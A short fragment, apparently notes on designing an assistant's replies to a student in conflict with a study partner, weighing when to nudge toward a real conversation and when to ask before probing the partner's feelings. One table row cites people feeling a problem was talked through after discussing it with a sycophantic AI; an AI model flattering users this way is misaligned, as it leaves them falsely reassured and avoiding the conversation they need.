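| "Could you say that to them before class starts?" | People felt they had talked a problem through enough after discussing it with a sycophantic AI, so a nudge towards the real conversation may help. | That a nudge overcomes this feeling, and that today is a good day for it |

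The question about the study partner's feelings suits a student who snapped at the partner for asking how a test went. It would be a bad question if the partner had been belittling the student for months, because the assistant would be asking the person who was hurt to do more of the understanding. The assistant can't tell from "I can't face this today" which of these happened, so it should find out before asking about the partner's feelings.
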